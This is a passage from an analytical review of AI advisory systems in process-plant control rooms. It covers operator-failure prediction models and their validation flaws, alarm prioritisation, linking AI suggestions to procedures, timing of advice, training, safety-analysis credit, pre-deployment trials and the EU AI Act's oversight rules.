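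Amazu and colleagues tested the Bayesian networks more thoroughly than Abbas and colleagues tested their hidden Markov model. They randomly split the data 1,000 times, each time training the networks on one part and testing them on the rest. But they don't mention keeping each participant's three scenarios together, so a network could have been trained on someone's first two scenarios and tested on the third. They don't describe how they validated the regression. Every case came from one plant and the same three faults, so the results can't show whether the models would work on other faults.

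### Inputs that already contain the outcome

The most serious problem is that some inputs become available too late to help. The number of alarms, the strongest predictor in the tree-augmented network, is counted over the whole scenario. In Scenario 3, the count even includes the reactor's highest temperature alarm, which is what counts as failure.

Response time has the same problem. In Scenario 3, it is survival time, so a high value is nearly the same as success. Nobody can calculate it until the temperature has spiked or the scenario has ended. In Scenario 2, participants who never switched to the backup nitrogen supply were to receive the label "error" instead of a time. The models therefore explain failures afterwards more than they predict them, though they can still be useful for studying what happened.

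Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that their models are static and plan to develop dynamic ones. A fair test of prediction would use only early data, say from the first five minutes, and would test the model on participants whose data were not used to train it. It should also compare the model with a simple temperature trend. If the trend predicts failure as well as the model, there is little reason to analyse what the operator clicks on.

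### Why most warnings could be false

A model might be less accurate in a real plant than in the experiment. Failures would also be much rarer there, because the researchers designed the experiment's scenario to be difficult. The following example assumes that the software detects 78 per cent of failures and gives a false warning in 5.9 per cent of successful cases, as the tree-augmented network did in the experiment. It also assumes an invented failure rate of 1 per cent.

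| Per 1,000 faults | 28% end in failure | 1% end in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 280 | 10 |
| Correct warnings | 218 | 8 |
| False warnings | 42 | 58 |
| Warnings that are correct | 84% | 12% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Accuracy of never warning | 72% | 99% |

When failures are rare, the software's accuracy rises to 94 per cent, but seven out of eight warnings are false. Software that never gave a warning would be 99 per cent accurate but would catch no failures. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of such software. A plant manager would need to know how many failures it catches, how early it catches them and how many false warnings it gives for each failure caught.

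The example also assumes one prediction per fault. A live system that predicts every second has many more chances to give a false warning. Waiting for several similar predictions in a row would reduce false warnings but leave the operator less time to act on a correct one.

### What to do with a prediction

Abbas and colleagues interviewed industry experts, operators and decision-makers, and suggested several uses for a system that predicts operator failure. The most direct is to tell the operator the likely consequences of continuing and suggest another course of action. Software could also compare the operator's settings with those of the reinforcement-learning agent and point out any difference.

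A prompt would probably appear when the operator was already busy. In an alarm flood, it would be one more message to read, and a warning that failure is likely doesn't show how to prevent it. If the prompt merely repeated an AI suggestion already on the screen, it would help only an operator who had overlooked or forgotten the suggestion. This could still be worthwhile, since some members of Group 4 overlooked suggestions.

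Alerting a supervisor instead would avoid burdening the operator. Supervisors already look out for inattentive colleagues, but Kim et al. point out that this takes a lot of work, is subjective and becomes harder when everyone sits at a computer. They propose sending attention data to supervisors during operation. The supervisor could then take over the less important alarms, for example, but phoning the operator to ask whether everything was all right might make things worse.

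The objection to this surveillance is that a company that scores its operators' clicks during emergencies could also use the scores to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Operators who knew this might try to raise their scores, perhaps by opening mimics they didn't need. Abbas and colleagues warn that disclosing an operator's state to a supervisor raises ethical questions, but leave the social and ethical effects to future research. Kim and colleagues mention privacy in connection with training and discuss protecting the data against theft and tampering, but such protection doesn't stop an employer with legitimate access from misusing the data.

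Abbas and colleagues propose asking the operator for permission to automate the recovery when the hidden Markov model predicts failure, high workload or low situation awareness. So far they have matched a hidden state only to failure, and they acknowledge that they have not yet explored its connection with workload and situation awareness. Automation could help in Scenario 3, where the agent's settings change too quickly for a person to follow.

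However, asking for permission makes the operator judge the automation just when the software considers them likely to fail. Someone who is overwhelmed may agree without checking, or refuse because they don't understand the request. This makes it hard to assign responsibility. If the operator refuses and the reactor overheats, the company could blame them for ignoring a warning, even if most earlier warnings had been false. If the operator agrees and the automation makes things worse, they approved an action they had no time to check. Abbas and colleagues intend the operator to make the final decision, but don't address who would be accountable in these cases.

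### No evidence yet from live use

Neither Abbas and colleagues nor Amazu and colleagues used these predictions to warn participants. Both analysed the logs afterwards, and Abbas and colleagues plan a further study with real-time predictions and interventions. Kim and colleagues also analysed their recordings after the sessions and didn't test feedback to a supervisor.

Newer prototypes for digital nuclear control rooms estimate an operator's workload and situation awareness during work, and at least one has run with a realistic simulator. This is closer to live use, but it mainly tests whether the software can produce the estimates. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published trial that gave live failure warnings to some control-room operators but not others and compared how many failed in each group.

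Analysing old recordings can't replace such a trial, because a warning changes what the operator does next. It might prompt them to look at the reactor temperature in time, or distract them from an adjustment they were about to make. Even a perfect prediction would be little use if the operator received it only a few seconds before the reactor overheated.

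## Designing AI support into procedures, alarms and training

In *Lessons Learnt*, Amazu and colleagues draw about twenty guidelines for control rooms from the formaldehyde experiment. Most respond to something that went wrong, but the researchers did not run a second experiment to test whether the changes helped. Some, such as giving a "close" button and an emergency shutdown button different colours, need little proof. Others could do harm, especially the advice to hold back AI suggestions until the operator asks for them.

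### Alarms before AI

A plant should probably prioritise its alarms before it adds AI suggestions. Coloured alarms are cheap, and they were the only feature that came with a significant fall in failures, in the alarm flood of Scenario 3. That result is no longer significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, so it supports starting with the alarms but doesn't prove that colours prevent accidents. Suggestions also compete with the alarm list for operators' attention, and when the list is disorganised, they add to what operators have to look at.

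Colour-coding is only one part of a full alarm rationalisation, in which engineers go through the alarms one by one and decide whether each should exist, how urgent it is and what the operator should do about it. Removing nuisance alarms might help more than colouring the rest, but the experiment didn't test this because none of the four groups had a shorter list. Amazu and colleagues recommend reviewing the alarms again after a few months of operation, when the plant has records of which ones go off together.

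Two closely related standards cover alarm management. The International Society of Automation (ISA) first published ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published its own version, IEC 62682, in 2014. The current IEC edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), applies to all alarms that reach the operator through the control system. It is less clear whether ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016) is still current. One shop lists it as current and another as "historical", so a plant that has to comply with it should ask ISA.

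Neither standard was written for the formaldehyde plant's suggestion box, and it is debatable whether a suggestion is an alarm. But in Group 4, the box could light up and prompt the operator to act before any alarm sounded, which to the operator made it an alarm without a priority. If engineers leave suggestions out of their alarm reviews, nobody will count how often they appear or notice that operators have good reason to ignore some of them. It would be safer to give each suggestion a priority and review it like any other alarm.

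### One set of instructions

Some members of Group 4 got confused when they followed the AI and the on-screen procedure together. The obvious remedy is to make the suggestion part of the procedure.

In the methanol tank example, the AI's diagnosis of a failed pressure control could open the low-pressure procedure on the screen and highlight the step for switching the nitrogen valve to manual. The recommended flow would appear in the next step, not in a separate box. Once the operator has set the flow, the highlight would move to the instruction to watch the pressure for two minutes, which also includes the step to go to next if the pressure doesn't rise. The troubleshooting steps would stay visible above, so the operator could see which checks the AI's diagnosis has replaced.

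Amazu and colleagues recommend that double-clicking an alarm should open its procedure, and that there should be a link wherever one procedure refers to another. They also recommend that suggestions be compatible with existing procedures, but their guidelines don't go as far as linking each suggestion to a procedure step. The nearest evidence for doing so comes from Hsieh's nuclear trial, in which people made fewer errors when the system directed them to full procedures, although their main task was to pick the right procedure.

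*Decision Making for Process Control Management in Control Rooms* (Amazu, Abbas and colleagues, 2023) reports an early survey that asked people in the process industry what they would improve. Only four people answered, too few to represent the industry. Their suggestions for procedures included a display of the next step and reminders to follow the procedure. On average, they ranked AI support last among five kinds of support, behind procedures, displays, training and the organisation of work.

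Engineers have to remove disagreements between the AI's suggestions and the procedure before linking the two. For example, the AI proposed a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres an hour, but the procedure allows only 5.2 to 5.5. Checking proposals against the procedure's range would prevent the system from showing operators the 5.6 figure.

However, advice linked to a procedure inherits that procedure's faults. The procedure may be out of date, or the AI may detect a situation that no procedure covers. The system could then recommend an action labelled as a departure from the procedure, or it could give only a warning. A warning is the safer default until the advice has been tested in such situations.

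Names, units and decimal places should be the same on the screen and in the procedure. Amazu and colleagues also recommend giving the limits along with the normal value. An operator who reads "5.4 (5.2 to 5.5)" knows that 5.3 is fine. These changes cost little, and Amazu and colleagues note that existing guidance on control centres and procedure writing already includes some of them. The changes are based on common sense and complaints from participants, with no counts of the errors they would prevent.

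The evidence for stating waiting times is somewhat better, because the observers saw people act too early when a procedure didn't give one. Amazu and colleagues would replace "monitor for a while" with an exact time. A time alone can mislead if the fault develops faster than the procedure's author expected, so the step should also give a reading at which to stop waiting. In Scenario 2, the step could state that the backup nitrogen takes two minutes to start and that the pump should run slowly in the meantime.

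### Showing whether an action worked

Confirmation could mean that the control system has received a command, that the equipment has responded, or that the plant is recovering. In Scenario 2, an operator who opens the nitrogen valve by hand has sent a valid command, but no nitrogen flows. A green tick that confirmed only the command would be worse than no tick. A useful message would be "valve open, no flow".

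Amazu and colleagues suggest unobtrusive pop-ups in plain language after each key action, because operators already have too many alarms. Participants liked the end-of-test message, but this is only weak evidence for showing messages during a fault. In Scenario 3, where people kept adjusting the reactor's cooling, a pop-up after every adjustment could become a nuisance. A line of text beside the control would give the same information without covering anything on the screen.

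The "what if" display that Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose could also help operators judge their actions. It should probably show the consequences of doing nothing as well as those of following the AI's recommendation, so that operators know how long they have to check the advice.

Suppose that the tank is at 101,300 pascals, that no nitrogen is flowing, and that the pump increases the gas volume by 1 per cent of its starting value each minute. These rates are invented. After t minutes, the pressure is

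P = 101,300 / (1 + 0.01 × t)

The pressure takes about 4.6 minutes to reach 96,800 pascals, the level defined in the diagram as loss of the tank. An operator who sees the time remaining knows they can look at the tank mimic for 30 seconds, but can't read the whole procedure twice.

A forecast also gives the operator a way to catch a wrong diagnosis. If the display predicts that the flow will rise to 5.4 as soon as the valve opens, and the flow stays at zero, something other than the pressure control has failed. But the forecast comes from the same model as the diagnosis, so it makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing until the flow fails to match the prediction. Engineers would also have to drop the model's assumption that the operator will do everything right, or the display couldn't show what happens if the operator acts two minutes late.

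The evidence on emergency controls is limited to two accidental clicks on the emergency shutdown button, one before and one after the researchers changed its colour. Amazu and colleagues recommend grouping buttons by function and keeping navigation buttons away from the emergency shutdown. Giving the shutdown button a colour that no other control uses would probably prevent most accidental clicks. A prompt asking "Shut down the plant?" would catch more, but it would also slow down an operator who needs to stop the plant. The button should be hard to confuse with others but easy to press, because a late shutdown can kill people, while an accidental one usually means lost production.

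### When to show the advice

Amazu and colleagues recommend that the system not show its suggestions immediately. Operators should use their own judgement first and turn to the AI only if they can't resolve the situation themselves. This is meant to keep them from depending entirely on the AI, and the researchers cite a 2005 article on nuclear plants in support of that principle. They also noticed that some participants used the AI only when short of time, and took this as a sign that it might work best as a supplement. This last argument is weak, because how people chose to use an unfamiliar tool doesn't show how it works best. Abbas and colleagues analysed the same experiment and came close to the opposite conclusion, that people should follow the AI precisely or let it act alone.

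The main drawback of showing suggestions only on request is that operators would react later. Group 4 reacted 169 seconds sooner than Group 3 in Scenario 1 and 204 seconds sooner in Scenario 2, partly because suggestions could appear before the alarm. Operators can't use their own judgement on a fault they haven't noticed. If Group 4 had received suggestions only on request, it would probably have started at about the same time as Group 3.

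A short delay would have a much smaller effect. If the system gave the warning at once but held back the recommended action for 30 seconds, and this added 30 seconds to every reaction time, Group 4 would lose 18 per cent of its head start in Scenario 1 and 15 per cent in Scenario 2. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the screen shows operators while they think, rather than whether they should think first.

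| Design | Shown at once | Head start | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Fault and action | Kept | Group 4 was faster but scored lower on spoken awareness questions |
| Everything on request | Nothing | Mostly lost | In judgements of criminal cases, forming a view first helped until people saw the wrong advice |
| Action on request | Fault | Mostly kept | In the space-capsule trial, 6 of 14 people with only a diagnosis followed a wrong one |
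| Diagnosis and action on request | The readings that don't fit together | Mostly kept | No group in the formaldehyde experiment had this design |

Agudo and colleagues' experiment on criminal cases is the most direct test of having people judge before they see the AI's advice. People lost most of the benefit of judging first once they saw wrong advice, and when the advice was right, they did worse without it. Plant operators might stick to a correct judgment more firmly, because they can test it by trying a control.

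Showing the fault immediately but the recommended action only on request may offer little protection against a wrong diagnosis. In the first space-capsule experiment, a diagnosis alone misled about as many people as a diagnosis with recommended actions, although the groups were small and the study of pilots in icing conditions suggested otherwise. Still, a person who has accepted a wrong diagnosis will usually choose the wrong remedy even without a recommendation.

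How much delay is worth accepting depends on how often the AI is wrong and how quickly faults develop. Suppose that judging first reduces the share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis from 43 per cent, as in that space-capsule experiment, to an invented 20 per cent. If the AI is wrong about a share w of faults, this prevents 0.23 × w errors per fault. Suppose also that the delay makes a share d of correctly advised operators act too late. The benefit and the cost are equal when

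0.23 × w = d × (1 − w)

If the AI is wrong about 5 per cent of faults, d is about 1.2 per cent, so the delay does more harm than good if it makes more than about one in 80 correctly advised operators act too late. If the AI is wrong about 20 per cent of faults, the limit rises to almost 6 per cent. This calculation assumes that both kinds of failure are equally bad, which they may not be. One rule won't suit every plant, because delaying the advice makes more sense when faults develop slowly and the AI is less reliable.

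For a plant like the one in the experiment, the most promising design probably shows immediately which readings conflict and which faults could explain them, and keeps the recommended action one click away. If the operator hasn't acted when a reading comes close to its limit, the recommendation should appear automatically, because the people who most need help in an alarm flood might never ask for it. This design combines results from quite different experiments, so before adopting it, a company should compare it with one that recommends an action immediately.

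### Training people to use advice that can be wrong

Amazu and colleagues recommend teaching procedures and displays together because they saw this help participants get used to both. They suggest walking operators through a few basic and critical procedures, explaining how to carry out each step and why it is there. They also want operators to know what the AI can do, how it helps and what its drawbacks are.

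Warning operators about the AI's drawbacks is unlikely to be enough, since many participants in the space-capsule trials followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. Seeing the aid fail worked much better, but practice with faults the aid missed didn't help people catch wrong diagnoses, so operators need to experience both kinds of failure. A course in which the AI is always right could make things worse by teaching operators that checking is a waste of time.

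Trainers could also include too many AI errors. If the AI is wrong in a third of the training scenarios but only rarely in the plant, operators may learn to ignore good advice. Trainers could reasonably copy the second space-capsule experiment, in which one early failure was followed by many correct diagnoses. Nobody knows how long the habit of checking would last in a control room, so repeating the exercise at regular drills seems sensible.

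Amazu and colleagues recommend retraining after every update, especially when terms change. Retraining matters even more when the AI itself is updated. A new version may be better on average but fail on faults the old one handled well, and operators will go on trusting it on those faults. Operators should also practise with the AI switched off. A plant has to be able to run when the software is down, and operators who have never handled a fault without the AI will have no good way to judge its advice.

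### What a safety analysis may assume

Before running a hazardous process, engineers estimate how often it could lead to an accident. In a layer of protection analysis, they multiply the frequency of an initial fault by the probability that each safeguard fails. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) describes two ways operators can figure in this analysis: their action could start an accident, or their response could be one of the safeguards. IEC 61511, a standard for safety systems in process plants, requires engineers to account for the operator's role.

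Suppose that the tank's pressure control fails once in ten years, that the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and that a relief device fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an accident is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. If a company assumed that AI suggestions halve the operator's failures, the result would be once in 20,000 years. The company could then use this improvement to justify leaving out some other safeguard, and if the assumption was wrong, the plant would be less safe than it was without the AI.

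The company should therefore take no credit for AI advice reducing human error unless it has evidence of the reduction. The formaldehyde experiment doesn't provide this evidence, because it found no clear fall in failures. Even if all 21 members of Group 4 had succeeded in every scenario, each result would still have been compatible with a failure rate of 13 per cent, slightly worse than the one in ten assumed above. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when n is 21 and p is 13 per cent. To support a rate below 5 per cent with the same confidence, researchers would need 59 successes in a row, each from a different operator.

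Engineers can't count the alarm and the AI suggestion as two separate safeguards. Both may depend on the same gauge, as three alarms did at Buncefield, and both depend on the same operator. If the gauge is faulty on 2 per cent of the occasions when it matters, any combination of alarms and suggestions that relies on it will fail on at least 2 per cent of them.

The analysis should also include the harm the AI could cause. Suppose that it gives a wrong suggestion about a healthy tank once every two years, and that operators follow 20 per cent of these suggestions, the lower end of what the space-capsule trials found. Operators would then disturb the tank because of the AI about once every ten years, as often as the pressure control fails in the example above. Most of these disturbances would probably be harmless, but the engineers have to show this for each kind of suggestion.

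Early warning is the strongest candidate for some credit because the gain in speed was large and clear. If tests show that the system detects a fault three minutes before the alarm, engineers could reasonably assume that the operator has three more minutes to respond. The credit would apply to the detection, not the advice, and a simple alarm that compares the nitrogen flow with the valve setting might justify the same credit.

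### Trials before use

A company could start by running the AI in a real control room with its suggestions hidden from the operators. Engineers would compare each suggestion with the fault, if any, that was later found. This would show how often the AI raises false warnings and give a first estimate of how often its diagnoses are wrong, without any risk to the plant. It would reveal little about how the AI handles rare, serious faults, which the company would need to test in a simulator.

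The simulator trials should use the plant's own trained crews, working together as they normally do. The trials should include correct, wrong, late and missing suggestions, and at least one alarm flood. Observers should count deviations from the procedure at each step, including those that the crew corrected. They should also judge which deviations did harm, ideally without knowing whether the AI was switched on. A crew that rejects a wrong suggestion, or leaves a procedure that doesn't fit the fault, has done the right thing. The company should decide before the trials what result would stop it from using the AI, because it will have spent a lot of money on the system by then.

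Existing standards help only in part, and plants are free to ignore them. Part 7 of ISO 11064, *Ergonomic design of control centres* (2006), covers how to evaluate a control centre, and ISO confirmed it in November 2025. Part 5 (2008) covers displays and controls and is being revised. Amazu and colleagues point out that the methods in the series range from paper-and-pencil techniques to experiments, but give little guidance on evaluating today's highly automated control rooms.

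The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing control-room designs, NUREG-0711, calls for validating the complete design with operating crews in a realistic simulator. This is a good model for a chemical company, even one that can't afford a nuclear plant's simulator. Most of the problems in the formaldehyde experiment arose from how the suggestions interacted with the alarms, procedures and controls, so testing the suggestion box on its own would miss them.

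### European rules on AI in control rooms

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system in a safe state. For an AI system that only advises operators, the last requirement would presumably mean that alarms and procedures still work when it is off. If operators may ignore its suggestions, the system already meets part of these requirements.

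The Act also requires suppliers to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because a warning did little to protect people in the space-capsule trials.

These rules probably would not apply to the formaldehyde plant. One way an AI system can be classified as high-risk is as a safety component in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, lists digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants. The Commission includes natural gas refining but not oil refining, and it excludes nuclear energy production because separate EU law covers it. Even in a listed sector, the rules apply only if a national government has identified the site's operator as critical. The other way is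 as a safety component of a product that EU product-safety law regulates, which a supplier would have to check for each system.

The Commission's examples also make it hard to tell whether software that advises operators is high-risk. The Commission counts software that detects anomalies in a power grid and supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns as high-risk. But it does not count software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, partly because the software "only enriches the decision-making options". It reasons that a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. This overlooks the possibility that an operator may act on the false warning, or rely on the software when it fails to warn of a real outage. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's own statement that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so can't by itself take the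 system out of the high-risk class.

The draft dates from May 2026, and lawmakers have since changed the definition it interprets. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance is not a safety component, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is. Whether an AI adviser's failure would do so depends largely on how often operators follow bad advice, which the trials with faulty aids measured. A supplier could hardly tell without a similar trial.

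The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems that private companies put into service before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Suppliers therefore have no official standard for showing that their human oversight works.

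Companies that supply or use AI, including those that run chemical plants, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whether or not the AI is high-risk. These measures must take into account the staff's experience and the setting in which they use the AI. Since July 2026, the law has stated explicitly that companies need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. A short course on the AI's suggestion box might therefore satisfy the law even if the operators had never seen the AI make a mistake.
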